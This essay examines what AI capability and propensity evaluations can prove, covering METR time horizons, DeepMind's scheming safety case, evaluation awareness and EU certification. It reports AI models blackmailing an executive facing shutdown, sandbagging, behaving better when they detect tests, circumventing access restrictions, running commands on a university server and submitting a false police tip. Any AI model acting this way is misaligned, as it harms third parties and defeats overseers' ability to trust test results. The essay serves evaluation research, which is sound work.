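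Barnett and Thiergart also hold that a test's failure to find an ability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. That is right about a quick test but probably too pessimistic about a thorough one. Suppose an authority thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If the testers would find the ability 90% of the time when it exists, not finding it lowers the chance to about 2.4%. If they would find it only 30% of the time, not finding it lowers the chance to about 15%. But nobody knows how often the testers would find an ability that exists. They could estimate this by practising on models in which colleagues had deliberately hidden an ability, but a new model's abilities may be hard to find for other reasons.

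How skilled testers must be also depends on who might use the ability. If the worry is misuse by people, testers only have to outdo the attackers. They may have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can likely outperform amateurs but might not match a state's specialists. Much of this advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the model's parameters.

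If the worry is that a model will act on its own, testers have to be better than the model at finding its abilities, because it might use ones they missed. It might also **sandbag**, or deliberately do badly on a test. Further training may bring out a hidden skill that people can demonstrate, but not one that no human has, because there are no examples to train on.

### Showing that a model can, and showing that it can't

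The company that sells the backup agent wants to prove that the agent can restore files. A few hundred successful restores under realistic conditions are good evidence of this. A design-level certificate needs such evidence because an agent that can't do its job can't do it safely. Poor elicitation matters less here because it makes the agent look less capable than it is, so the authority will err towards refusing to certify it.

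The bigger risk for a buyer is that test tasks are unlike the job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard the group expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but on these tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

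In an **inability argument**, testers instead find that a model can't do certain dangerous tasks, and the developer concludes that it could not cause the harm even if it tried. In the notation for the backup agent, P(harm | this use, K) would be zero or close to zero for every use and every K. The claim would cover hospitals that ignore the manual and users with hostile intentions. It would also cover a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, as long as the test results reflect its real ability. The developer would not have to establish what the model tends to do, which is much harder.

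Testers have no theory for determining which skills a model needs to cause a given harm, or whether it has them. This weakens the argument, which developers understandably like, that a model can't cause a harm because it lacks the skills. The similar argument that a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb is stronger because physicists know what a nuclear explosion requires.

The argument also works only for harms that take unusual skill. The backup agent can wipe a ward's records with one ordinary command, so no test could show that it can't.

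### What a 27-hour time horizon means

METR's best-known measure is a model's **50% time horizon**, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model is often several times faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers.

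Few buyers would accept a tool that fails half the time, so they need to know what the model can do more reliably. The simplest estimate assumes that it has the same chance of going wrong in each hour's worth of human work and never recovers from a mistake. If h is the 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), and the horizon at success rate q is

h × ln(1/q) / ln 2.

For h = 27 hours, this gives about 8.7 hours at an 80% success rate and 23 minutes at 99%. It gives 1.4 seconds at the backup agent's tolerance of one failure in 100,000.

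METR's measured time horizons fall faster between 50% and 80% success than a constant failure rate would predict. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, whereas a constant failure rate would have given 44 minutes at 80%. For Claude Mythos Preview, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. When METR added that model to its chart, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, but even a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours would imply 5.2 hours at 80% under a constant failure rate.

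The constant-rate model fails mainly because it treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. It implies that GPT-5 has a roughly even chance of completing any two-hour task. For tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, six attempts at the same task should then all succeed or all fail no more than about 7% of the time. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third of the tasks in this range and always failed at another third. Its 50% success rate therefore largely reflects differences between tasks rather than random slips, and a buyer can't tell from the time horizon whether a particular task is one that GPT-5 tends to complete or one that it tends to fail.

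METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the success rate against the logarithm of task length. The table compares the constant rate with a logistic curve that starts from the same 27 hours and has the slope implied by GPT-5's two figures.

| Chance of success | Task length, constant failure rate | Task length, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
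| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 1% | 180 hours | 7,600 hours |

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Estimating them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. By the rule of three, showing a 99% success rate takes about 300 suitable tasks without a failure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks of all lengths and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI models as tasks that take people 30 minutes. The estimate of 23 minutes lies inside that range, so giving the model shorter jobs might not make it much more reliable.

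Someone who fears the model has to look at the low success rates in the table, because an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a 50% chance on each attempt. At 1% per attempt, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Retrying won't help with a task that the model always fails, but a 27-hour horizon doesn't show that a model is unable to do a month's work. The 1% horizon is 180 hours on one curve and 7,600 hours on the other, and no data exist to choose between them.

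Even the 50% figure is uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. There were few long tasks, and testers had often guessed how long they would take humans. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours. In March, METR (2026) lowered recent results by up to 20% after correcting a modelling mistake. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

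One problem is that the tests have become too easy. By January, METR (2026) had relatively few tasks left that the latest models couldn't do. When a model passes almost every task, the test can still show that the model is capable, but it gives no evidence of inability. Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks, which helps until models pass those too.

Test scores may also overstate or understate what a system can do in the real world. METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to grade, and agents do worse on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares 80% horizons on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google with benchmark-based estimates for the same models. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

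METR also tried tasks that call for judgement, and its staff thought none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model may do considerably better outside a test, where nobody has restricted its methods, so its score may understate how dangerous it is. A safety authority should therefore worry more about scores that are too low than about scores that are too high, though the reverse is true for a buyer.

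### DeepMind's argument from inability

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. It concerned **scheming**, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. The company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way. The argument has two premises:

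- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of itself and its surroundings.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The developer also needs only one of the two abilities to be missing. Suppose it is 80% sure that the model lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If the abilities are independent, the chance that the model has both is 4%. But better models tend to be better at many things, and if models gain these two abilities together, the chance could be as high as 20%.

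For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in the case. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly and releasing its tests. They had little contact with the company, so some of what they found missing may exist but be unpublished. They also judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether it had ever supported one.

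The reviewers' best objection is to the premise about stealth. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers cited two accidents in response. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software deployment caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. In each case, one change that nobody had hidden got past ordinary checks into a system with great reach.

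The Knight Capital loss was below the $1 billion at which the reviewers' definition of severe harm starts, but the CrowdStrike losses were above it. Although both incidents were accidents and DeepMind's case is about deliberate harm, they still count against the premise. If a careless engineer can do this much damage with a single change, a model with the same access and bad intentions might not need exceptional stealth.

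For the other premise, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model doesn't reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks them in actual use. The support differs because passing a test shows that a model has an ability, while failing one doesn't rule it out.

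Barrett and colleagues then wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments for the opposite conclusion:

- **The tests can't bear the weight.** DeepMind hadn't proved that the model wasn't sandbagging, the tests overlapped more than their number suggested, and the model in use might have tools or memory that it lacked in testing.
- **Human oversight is weaker than the case assumes.** AI systems work faster than employees, copies of one model can fail together, and reviewers get tired or trust what they see.
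- **Testing the product isn't enough.** In aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, assessors also examine how the organisation works, because a test describes a system only at the time of the test.

No one may be able to strictly prove yet that a model isn't sandbagging. It would be reasonable to ask for evidence instead, and to ask for more of it when the model could do more harm. The complaint about tools and memory is harder to answer, because the developer decides what the deployed system includes and could test that system.

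### How long an inability lasts

The reviewers also wanted to know when the safety case would expire. According to its model card, DeepMind sets its alert thresholds low enough that if a model stays below one, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level too. But those later models are different systems, and DeepMind is trying to make them better. Situational awareness makes an AI product more useful, and the safety case depends partly on the model lacking it. Barrett and colleagues therefore think a safety case should state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

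A margin between the alert threshold and the dangerous level can cover some of this change. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons become about 3.2 times as long between tests six months apart and about ten times as long between tests a year apart, so the margin has to be wider than the growth between tests. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that any margin is dependable, because a model could acquire the warning signs and the dangerous ability at the same time. Test results may also become outdated without a new version of the model, as they did when researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo a better scaffold.

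For some harms, it is already hard to argue that AI systems are unable to cause them. In the first half of 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, in which agents run without human knowledge. This is far from proof that they could do it, but it is enough to defeat a safety argument that depends on their being unable to.

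Evaluators still judge that models can't do some harder tasks, though with less confidence. In its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was "uncertain" but thought it "unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR relied on tests, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher, and Anthropic had a chance to edit the text before METR approved it. This expert opinion is useful, but unlike a demonstrated inability, it can't support a claim about every use of the model. When a model may have a dangerous ability, its developer has to show that something would stop the model from causing harm or that the model wouldn't try.

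## What do tests of behaviour show about how a model will act in use?

Developers who want to show that a model wouldn't try to cause harm rely mostly on **propensity evaluations**. Testers put the model in situations where it could act well or badly and count how often it acts badly. The backup agent can wipe a volume, so testers would want to know how often it does so when, say, the disks are nearly full, the job is late and the only files left to delete look important.

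### A rate over chosen situations

Most propensity evaluations run roughly like this:

1. Testers write scenarios. Each one gives the model a task, some background, perhaps some tools, and an opportunity to misbehave.
2. They run each scenario many times, because the model's output varies from run to run.
3. A person, a fixed rule or another AI model reads each transcript and marks whether the behaviour occurred.

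The result is a percentage. If scenario i makes up a share vᵢ of the runs and the model misbehaves in it with probability hᵢ, testers measure

test rate = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + …

This sum has the same form as the backup agent's failure rate, except that the testers choose the shares instead of the hospital's work determining them. Correcting for a different mix doesn't help if the hᵢ themselves change because the model behaves differently in use.

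A single model's measured failure rate can vary widely with the choice of situations. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives a total failure rate of 0.8% on one test. On another, which looked for destructive actions in coding sessions, the rate was 18% to 25%. In that test, testers wrote the start of the model's own turn (a technique called prefill), so the model may already have been partway into a bad course of action. When Anthropic monitored the model's individual responses, fewer than 0.01% circumvented a restriction. All of these figures could be accurate, because they are averages over different situations.

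The last figure would be compatible with the much higher rate in a test by the company Aikido Security, even if both described the same model. The test recreated a real incident at an Australian gym. ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026) reports that in 9 of 10 runs, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 got round a limit on how far ahead members could book. Twice it went on to cancel another member's confirmed booking. Suppose a restriction that the model could get round comes up in one completion in 10,000, and the model gets round it nine times in ten. The model then gets round a restriction in 0.009% of completions.

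The rate of circumvention also depends on whether it is counted per completion or per job. A long job might take an agent 100 completions. If completions are independent and 0.01% of them include a circumvention, about 1% of such jobs would include at least one.

Some testers want to find out how a model can misbehave rather than how often it does. Anthropic describes case studies meant to find concrete examples, such as an agent that alters records or hides a code change, so that developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards. One bad run is enough for that purpose, and it doesn't matter much if the scenario is contrived. But it is a mistake to quote the percentage of bad runs in such a scenario as a forecast of how often the model will misbehave in use.

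Grading errors limit how low a rate of misbehaviour testers can measure. Suppose a model misbehaves in one run in 1,000, and an automatic grader catches 90% of these runs but wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. The grader will flag about 1.1% of all runs, eleven times the true rate of misbehaviour, and more than nine in ten of those flags will be false alarms. People can reread the flagged runs and remove the false alarms, but they are much less likely to reread the runs that passed, so they will probably not find the 10% of bad runs that the grader missed.

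### Saying and doing

The easiest tests to run don't have the model act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a hypothetical situation in a few lines and have the model choose a response. In one item, the model is a babysitter and can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained.

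Psychologists use questionnaires to measure traits such as extraversion, but they check that people who score as extraverts also behave like extraverts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that inferring an AI's behaviour from its answers requires assuming that a model's answers predict how agents built on it will act, and that its behaviour in one real situation predicts its behaviour in another. They mainly dispute the first assumption.

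A questionnaire might tell a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow, that it has access to the file system, and that it could secretly copy itself, and then ask whether it would. An agent working in the same company would have to piece these facts together from an email about a software update, found among chat messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, and it would have to work out its options itself. It would also act in many small steps and see the result of each one, and its scaffold would supply memory and prompt it to plan.

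Models also often change their answers when testers reword a question without changing its meaning. If a model says in response to one wording that it would copy itself, and in response to another that it wouldn't, at least one answer incorrectly predicts what it would do.

The strongest evidence in Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's paper comes from direct comparisons of how models behave in chat and as agents. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out when embedded in an agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model standard safety training, after which it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Other evidence in the paper is less relevant. In one study, a better scaffold raised the share of a model's solutions that beat the median human from 13.6% to 59.1%. This shows that scaffolds change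 what a model can do, but it is weak evidence of what the model prefers to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and treat the size of the gap as an open question.

Questionnaires can still be useful as warnings. If a model gave an answer that would endanger the child, its developer would have good reason to investigate before giving it tools. A good answer is much weaker evidence, since a model can give the answer people want and still act differently.

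### The same advice for different people

Even when testers observe the behaviour itself, its effects may depend on who receives it. Advice to use spare income to pay off a loan early may be sensible for someone with savings but risky for someone about to lose their job.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much the safety of a model's answer depends on who receives it. They drew on Reddit posts to write 48 questions about health and money that anybody might ask, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a client whose profile it was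 given.

| User's vulnerability | Rating without the profile | Rating with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium, health advice | 5 | 4 |
| Medium, financial advice | 5 | About 5 |
| High | 5 | 3 |

On this scale, 5 is "safe" and 3 is "somewhat unsafe". The models' answers were identical in both columns, so the difference in ratings came entirely from what the grader knew. An overall average would hide the low ratings for vulnerable people. Suppose 80% of the people asking about health have low vulnerability and get answers rated 5.5, 15% have medium vulnerability and get 4, and 5% have high vulnerability and get 3. The average is 5.15, which still counts as safe.

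Real users may describe their circumstances, so Kempermann and colleagues tested the effect of adding one, three or five facts about the user to each question. With more facts, ratings for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but ratings with and without the profile still differed by about one point. Users' choice of what to disclose didn't seem to be the problem. For health questions, the five facts that users said they were most likely to mention included an average of 4.5 of the professionals' top five.

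These numbers are best read as showing the direction of the difference, not its size. Nobody compared o3's ratings with those of human experts, and a grader that has just read about a user's misfortunes may give almost any advice a lower score. There were also only three profiles for each level of vulnerability on each theme, and they weren't a representative sample of users. But a developer who reports one safety score for all users should at least have checked whether it holds for the most vulnerable ones.

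### When the model recognises a test

**Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make a test less informative, just as a company learns little from inspecting its restaurants if the cooks know which customers are inspectors. It undermines a propensity evaluation only if the model can tell tests from real use, does so without being prompted, and behaves differently as a result.

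*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing, and the human comparison group reached 0.92. Both models and people were better at spotting tests when the transcript showed an agent at work.

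Models also recognise tests without being prompted. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model's outputs often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment.

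The clearest link between a model's behaviour and whether it says it is being tested comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. An agent that handles a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one version, the model considered whether the situation was real before it acted. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it stated that the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was in a test.

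This comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the restraint, because something else about a run could have affected both. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) did find causal evidence that awareness of being tested lowered the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3. After training against covert misbehaviour, the model's rate fell from 13% to 0.4%, but because of this effect, part of the improvement may apply only to tests.

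If a model recognises a share a of the tests, testers measure

test rate = a × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't).

If the model recognised 80% of tests, the two blackmail figures would give a measured rate of 16.2%, less than a third of the 55.1% that would apply in use if it took every real situation for real. Testers can't simply correct for this, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

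A model may also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had information that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. To check whether this false belief fully explained their actions, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

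### Other tools and permissions

Customers use a model as part of a product that has its own instructions, data, tools and filters. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, describes how the same fault can have different effects in different products. A general-purpose model that makes things up may invent a historical fact. The same tendency may lead a customer service chatbot to invent a refund policy, or an agent with access to payments to issue the wrong refund.

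The guide recommends that testers use a product the way its users would, with the same filters, memory and tools, and that they reproduce what the tools return. This is more work than it sounds. Suppose the backup agent uses a tool that lists the files each ward has open. The tool always works in testing, but one night at the hospital it times out and returns an empty list. The agent takes this to mean that nobody is using any files. Its tendency to delete idle files hasn't changed, but it now deletes files that staff are working on.

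Some differences in setup make a model look less safe in a test than it would be in use. The models in Anthropic's four security incidents ran without the safeguards that it adds to released models, as is standard in such exercises, and prefill can make a coding test harsher than ordinary work. So a rate measured in a test can't be treated as a worst case or a best case until somebody has listed the differences. A developer that sells access to a bare model can't list them all, because other companies build most of the scaffolds, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out.

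### What Claude did on real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a series of unintended actions by its models on real websites, during evaluations and in the company's own work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts them in four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form when the model should not have
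- working around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get round limits in a tool that fetches web pages

The form that attracted most attention was a Philadelphia police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and included the form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the site contained no description, and submitted the form without a name. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't forbid submitting forms in general, so a grader who checked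 the run only against that list might have passed it.

Other cases took more skill. Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's online tool for a scientific analysis but couldn't reach it. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, and used it to read the script's own code. There it found a flaw that let outsiders run commands, and it ran some. Claude Mythos 5, while helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee.

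Anthropic says most of the behaviours are forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. It thinks the police tip was different, because the model seems to have been producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. The company called the real-world impact minimal. In the Philadelphia case, that was partly due to luck, or at least to someone else's safeguard. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the police site's records and never reached the police.

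It is hard to say how often such things happen. The October report describes examples identified so far, which give a minimum count but no rate. Anthropic's earlier search for security incidents shows how hard it is to turn a count into a rate. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After the company came across a fourth, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and a first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing as severe, so the rate became one in 120 million. Neither rate is much use as a forecast, because all four incidents came from exercises built by the same partner, in which the models had internet access by mistake. The relevant rate is the share of those runs that led to an incident.

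The searches also depended on what people thought to look for. The fourth incident happened in January and was discovered in August, when staff were assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic discovered the police tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent.

### What earlier reports had claimed

Few of these cases contradict what Anthropic had said before, because its claims were narrower than a casual reader might have assumed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was its first to include a detailed alignment assessment, which covered a wide range of risks already identified in its research. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. That claim is compatible with a false tip in a spam folder, and with much behaviour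 that a website's owner would reasonably object to.

The monitoring figure for Claude Mythos Preview showed that the model sometimes circumvented restrictions, but a percentage of completions doesn't distinguish between using a link shortener and running commands on a university's server. The severity of the worst case matters at least as much as the rate, and people can judge that severity only by reading transcripts.

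In September, Anthropic considered the behaviour in the security incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That claim looks weaker after October, because the researcher's statistics project was ordinary work and a model got round an access restriction there too. The claim may still be right about break-ins as severe as those in the security incidents.

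Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built tools that blocked every described case in its own trials, though they may miss new ones. The company acknowledges that alignment training alone isn't yet sufficient. Cutting off the internet makes testing safer, but also less like real use and perhaps easier for a model to recognise. Singapore AISI recommends both realistic conditions and enough isolation to protect live systems, but testers of web agents will often have to trade some of one for the other.

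### Tests built from real use

One response is to build tests from people's past use of AI systems. Testers take a recorded conversation, remove the old model's last reply, have a new model write its own, and grade that. The test then has a realistic mix of requests and fewer contrived details that might suggest to the model that it is being tested. In December 2025 OpenAI described tests of this kind, which it calls production evaluations. Testers who write their own scenarios can get part of the benefit by comparing them with real user logs, as Singapore AISI suggests.

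The vendor could test the backup agent by replaying last year's deletion jobs against saved copies of the storage. Replaying 50 jobs a day from one hospital gives 18,250 jobs, and if the agent made no errors, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 1 in 6,000. Replaying jobs from 400 such hospitals would give 7.3 million, which would lower that bound to about 1 in 2.4 million if the jobs were independent. Past jobs also make the agent's decisions easier to grade, because the vendor can look up which files staff asked for in the months afterwards.

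Replaying recorded conversations with a new model has limits, though. The users were replying to the old model, so once the new model does something different, testers have to guess what would have happened next. To replay an agent's work, testers also need a convincing imitation of the files and websites its tools used at the time. People will also give a more capable model new kinds of work that don't appear in the old logs. Developers hold most of the records and can't share them freely for privacy reasons, although Kempermann and colleagues suggest that users could donate conversations. Where failures are too rare to appear in the sample, testers still have to extrapolate.

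Monitoring after release avoids most of these problems because it covers the actual product and its actual users. As with medical devices, though, somebody has to recognise the failures, and this happens only after the harm has occurred. Suppose the backup agent starts to lose needed records in one job in 100,000 at 400 hospitals, and the vendor takes 72 days to notice, as Anthropic did with the police tip. In that time the agents would complete 1.44 million jobs and lose needed records in about 14 of them. If deleted files remain recoverable for 90 days, the hospitals could still restore all the records, but they would have 18 days left to restore the earliest.

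Outsiders also depend on the company to report what it finds. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight group Transluce, quoted by Bot Mutiny, welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosure and said it showed the need for independent verification.

### Comparing one model with another

Defenders of propensity evaluations can also argue that the measured rates are useful for comparing models even if they are inaccurate, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too low still shows whether someone has gained weight. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one in the same scenarios, that is a reason to prefer it. Singapore AISI recommends comparing a system with earlier versions, similar systems or human performance where an absolute threshold is hard to define. It would treat some failures as unacceptable however well the system does overall.

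A lower rate of misbehaviour in tests is good evidence that a new model will misbehave less in use than an old one if the test distorts both models' rates by about the same factor. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can make the distortion differ. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 2% of real situations and recognises 10% of tests, while a new model misbehaves in 3% of real situations and recognises 70% of tests. If both behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test, testers will measure rates of 1.8% for the old model and 0.9% for the new one. The new model will appear to misbehave half as often as the old one, when it actually misbehaves 1.5 times as often in use.

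Differences in ability also make it harder to compare models by their test results. Claude Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on the tests of destructive behaviour in its system card. But it also found a flaw in a university's code that a weaker model might have missed, so its misbehaviour, though rarer, could do more damage. A buyer comparing two models should therefore look at how often each one appeared to recognise the tests and at the worst thing each one did.

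The table sorts common claims by how far current evaluations support them.

| Claim | Support | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this task | Good | One genuine success |
| The model sometimes misbehaves in this way | Good | One genuine case |
| It misbehaved in 2% of runs of these scenarios | Good | A grader that people have checked |
| Model A misbehaves less than model B in these scenarios | Good | The same setup for both, and enough different scenarios |
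| Model A will misbehave less than model B in use | With added assumptions | Both recognise tests about equally often and will get similar work and tools |
| This product fails in at most a share p of uses | With added assumptions | The tests match its tools, users and mix of work, the model acts the same when tested, and there are enough independent runs |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | With added assumptions | The testers' elicitation was at least as good as that of anyone who might use the ability |
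| The product has caused no serious harm so far | With added assumptions | The logs are complete and the search would have found such harm |
| The product is safe for every kind of user | Not supported | Separate results for each group, graded with its circumstances in view, which testers rarely have |
| The model will never misbehave in this way | Not supported | No finite number of clean runs can show it |
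| The agent will act safely on tonight's job | Not supported | Facts about tonight that no earlier test contains |

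## Can a general-purpose model be certified when it has no single intended use?

A general-purpose AI model can draft a contract, look for flaws in a computer network or decide which of a hospital's files to delete. Reviewers of weapons and medical devices use a product's stated purpose to decide what to test. The maker of IDx-DR said its software looks for diabetic eye disease in adults, so the FDA knew whom a trial should enrol, what counted as an error and how much harm an error could do. If the maker had said only that the software answers questions about pictures, the agency would not have known any of these things.

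Testers would learn little about any one use of a model from its average failure rate across all uses. If one in a million requests were a deletion job, and the model destroyed needed records in every one of those jobs, its overall failure rate would rise by only one in a million. Nobody knows all the uses either. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), part of a US government report, warns that the uses of such models may be "diverse and unpredictable".

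A design-level claim that a bare model can be used safely would be nearly empty, because any model has some harmless use, such as suggesting names for a cat. The claim that every use is acceptably safe is false for almost any capable model. A useful certificate needs a claim between these two, so somebody has to specify either a use or a particular harm.

### What the EU asks of systems and of models

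The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates AI systems according to their purpose and sets separate duties for the general-purpose models inside them. The company that supplies a system (the "provider") states its intended purpose, including the conditions of use, and must also plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3 defines this as use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". A provider can easily foresee a technician approving deletion lists without reading them, but probably not a technician asking the backup agent to diagnose a rash.

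The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or keep machinery safe. Providers must put these through a **conformity assessment** before sale. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, explain how this works for a safety component in a machine. An independent organisation approved by a national authority examines the design and its documents. On one route, it inspects a sample, and the manufacturer then vouches that later units match. On another, it inspects the individual unit that a customer will receive. Even that inspection does not cover each occasion on which the machine is used. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider does the assessment itself.

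The developer of a general-purpose model has different duties. It must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer must also test it, reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties produce evidence about the model, but nobody certifies that it is safe for any particular task. The European Commission notes in its FAQ that both sets of rules can apply to an AI agent.

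The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect a year later, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery and medical devices.

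The approach is weak when a customer changes a system's purpose. If the change makes the system high-risk, whoever made it legally becomes the system's provider. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its Copilot assistant, but someone in a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. The company might then have a provider's duties without realising it, which a lawyer quoted in the article calls a potential "massive time bomb".

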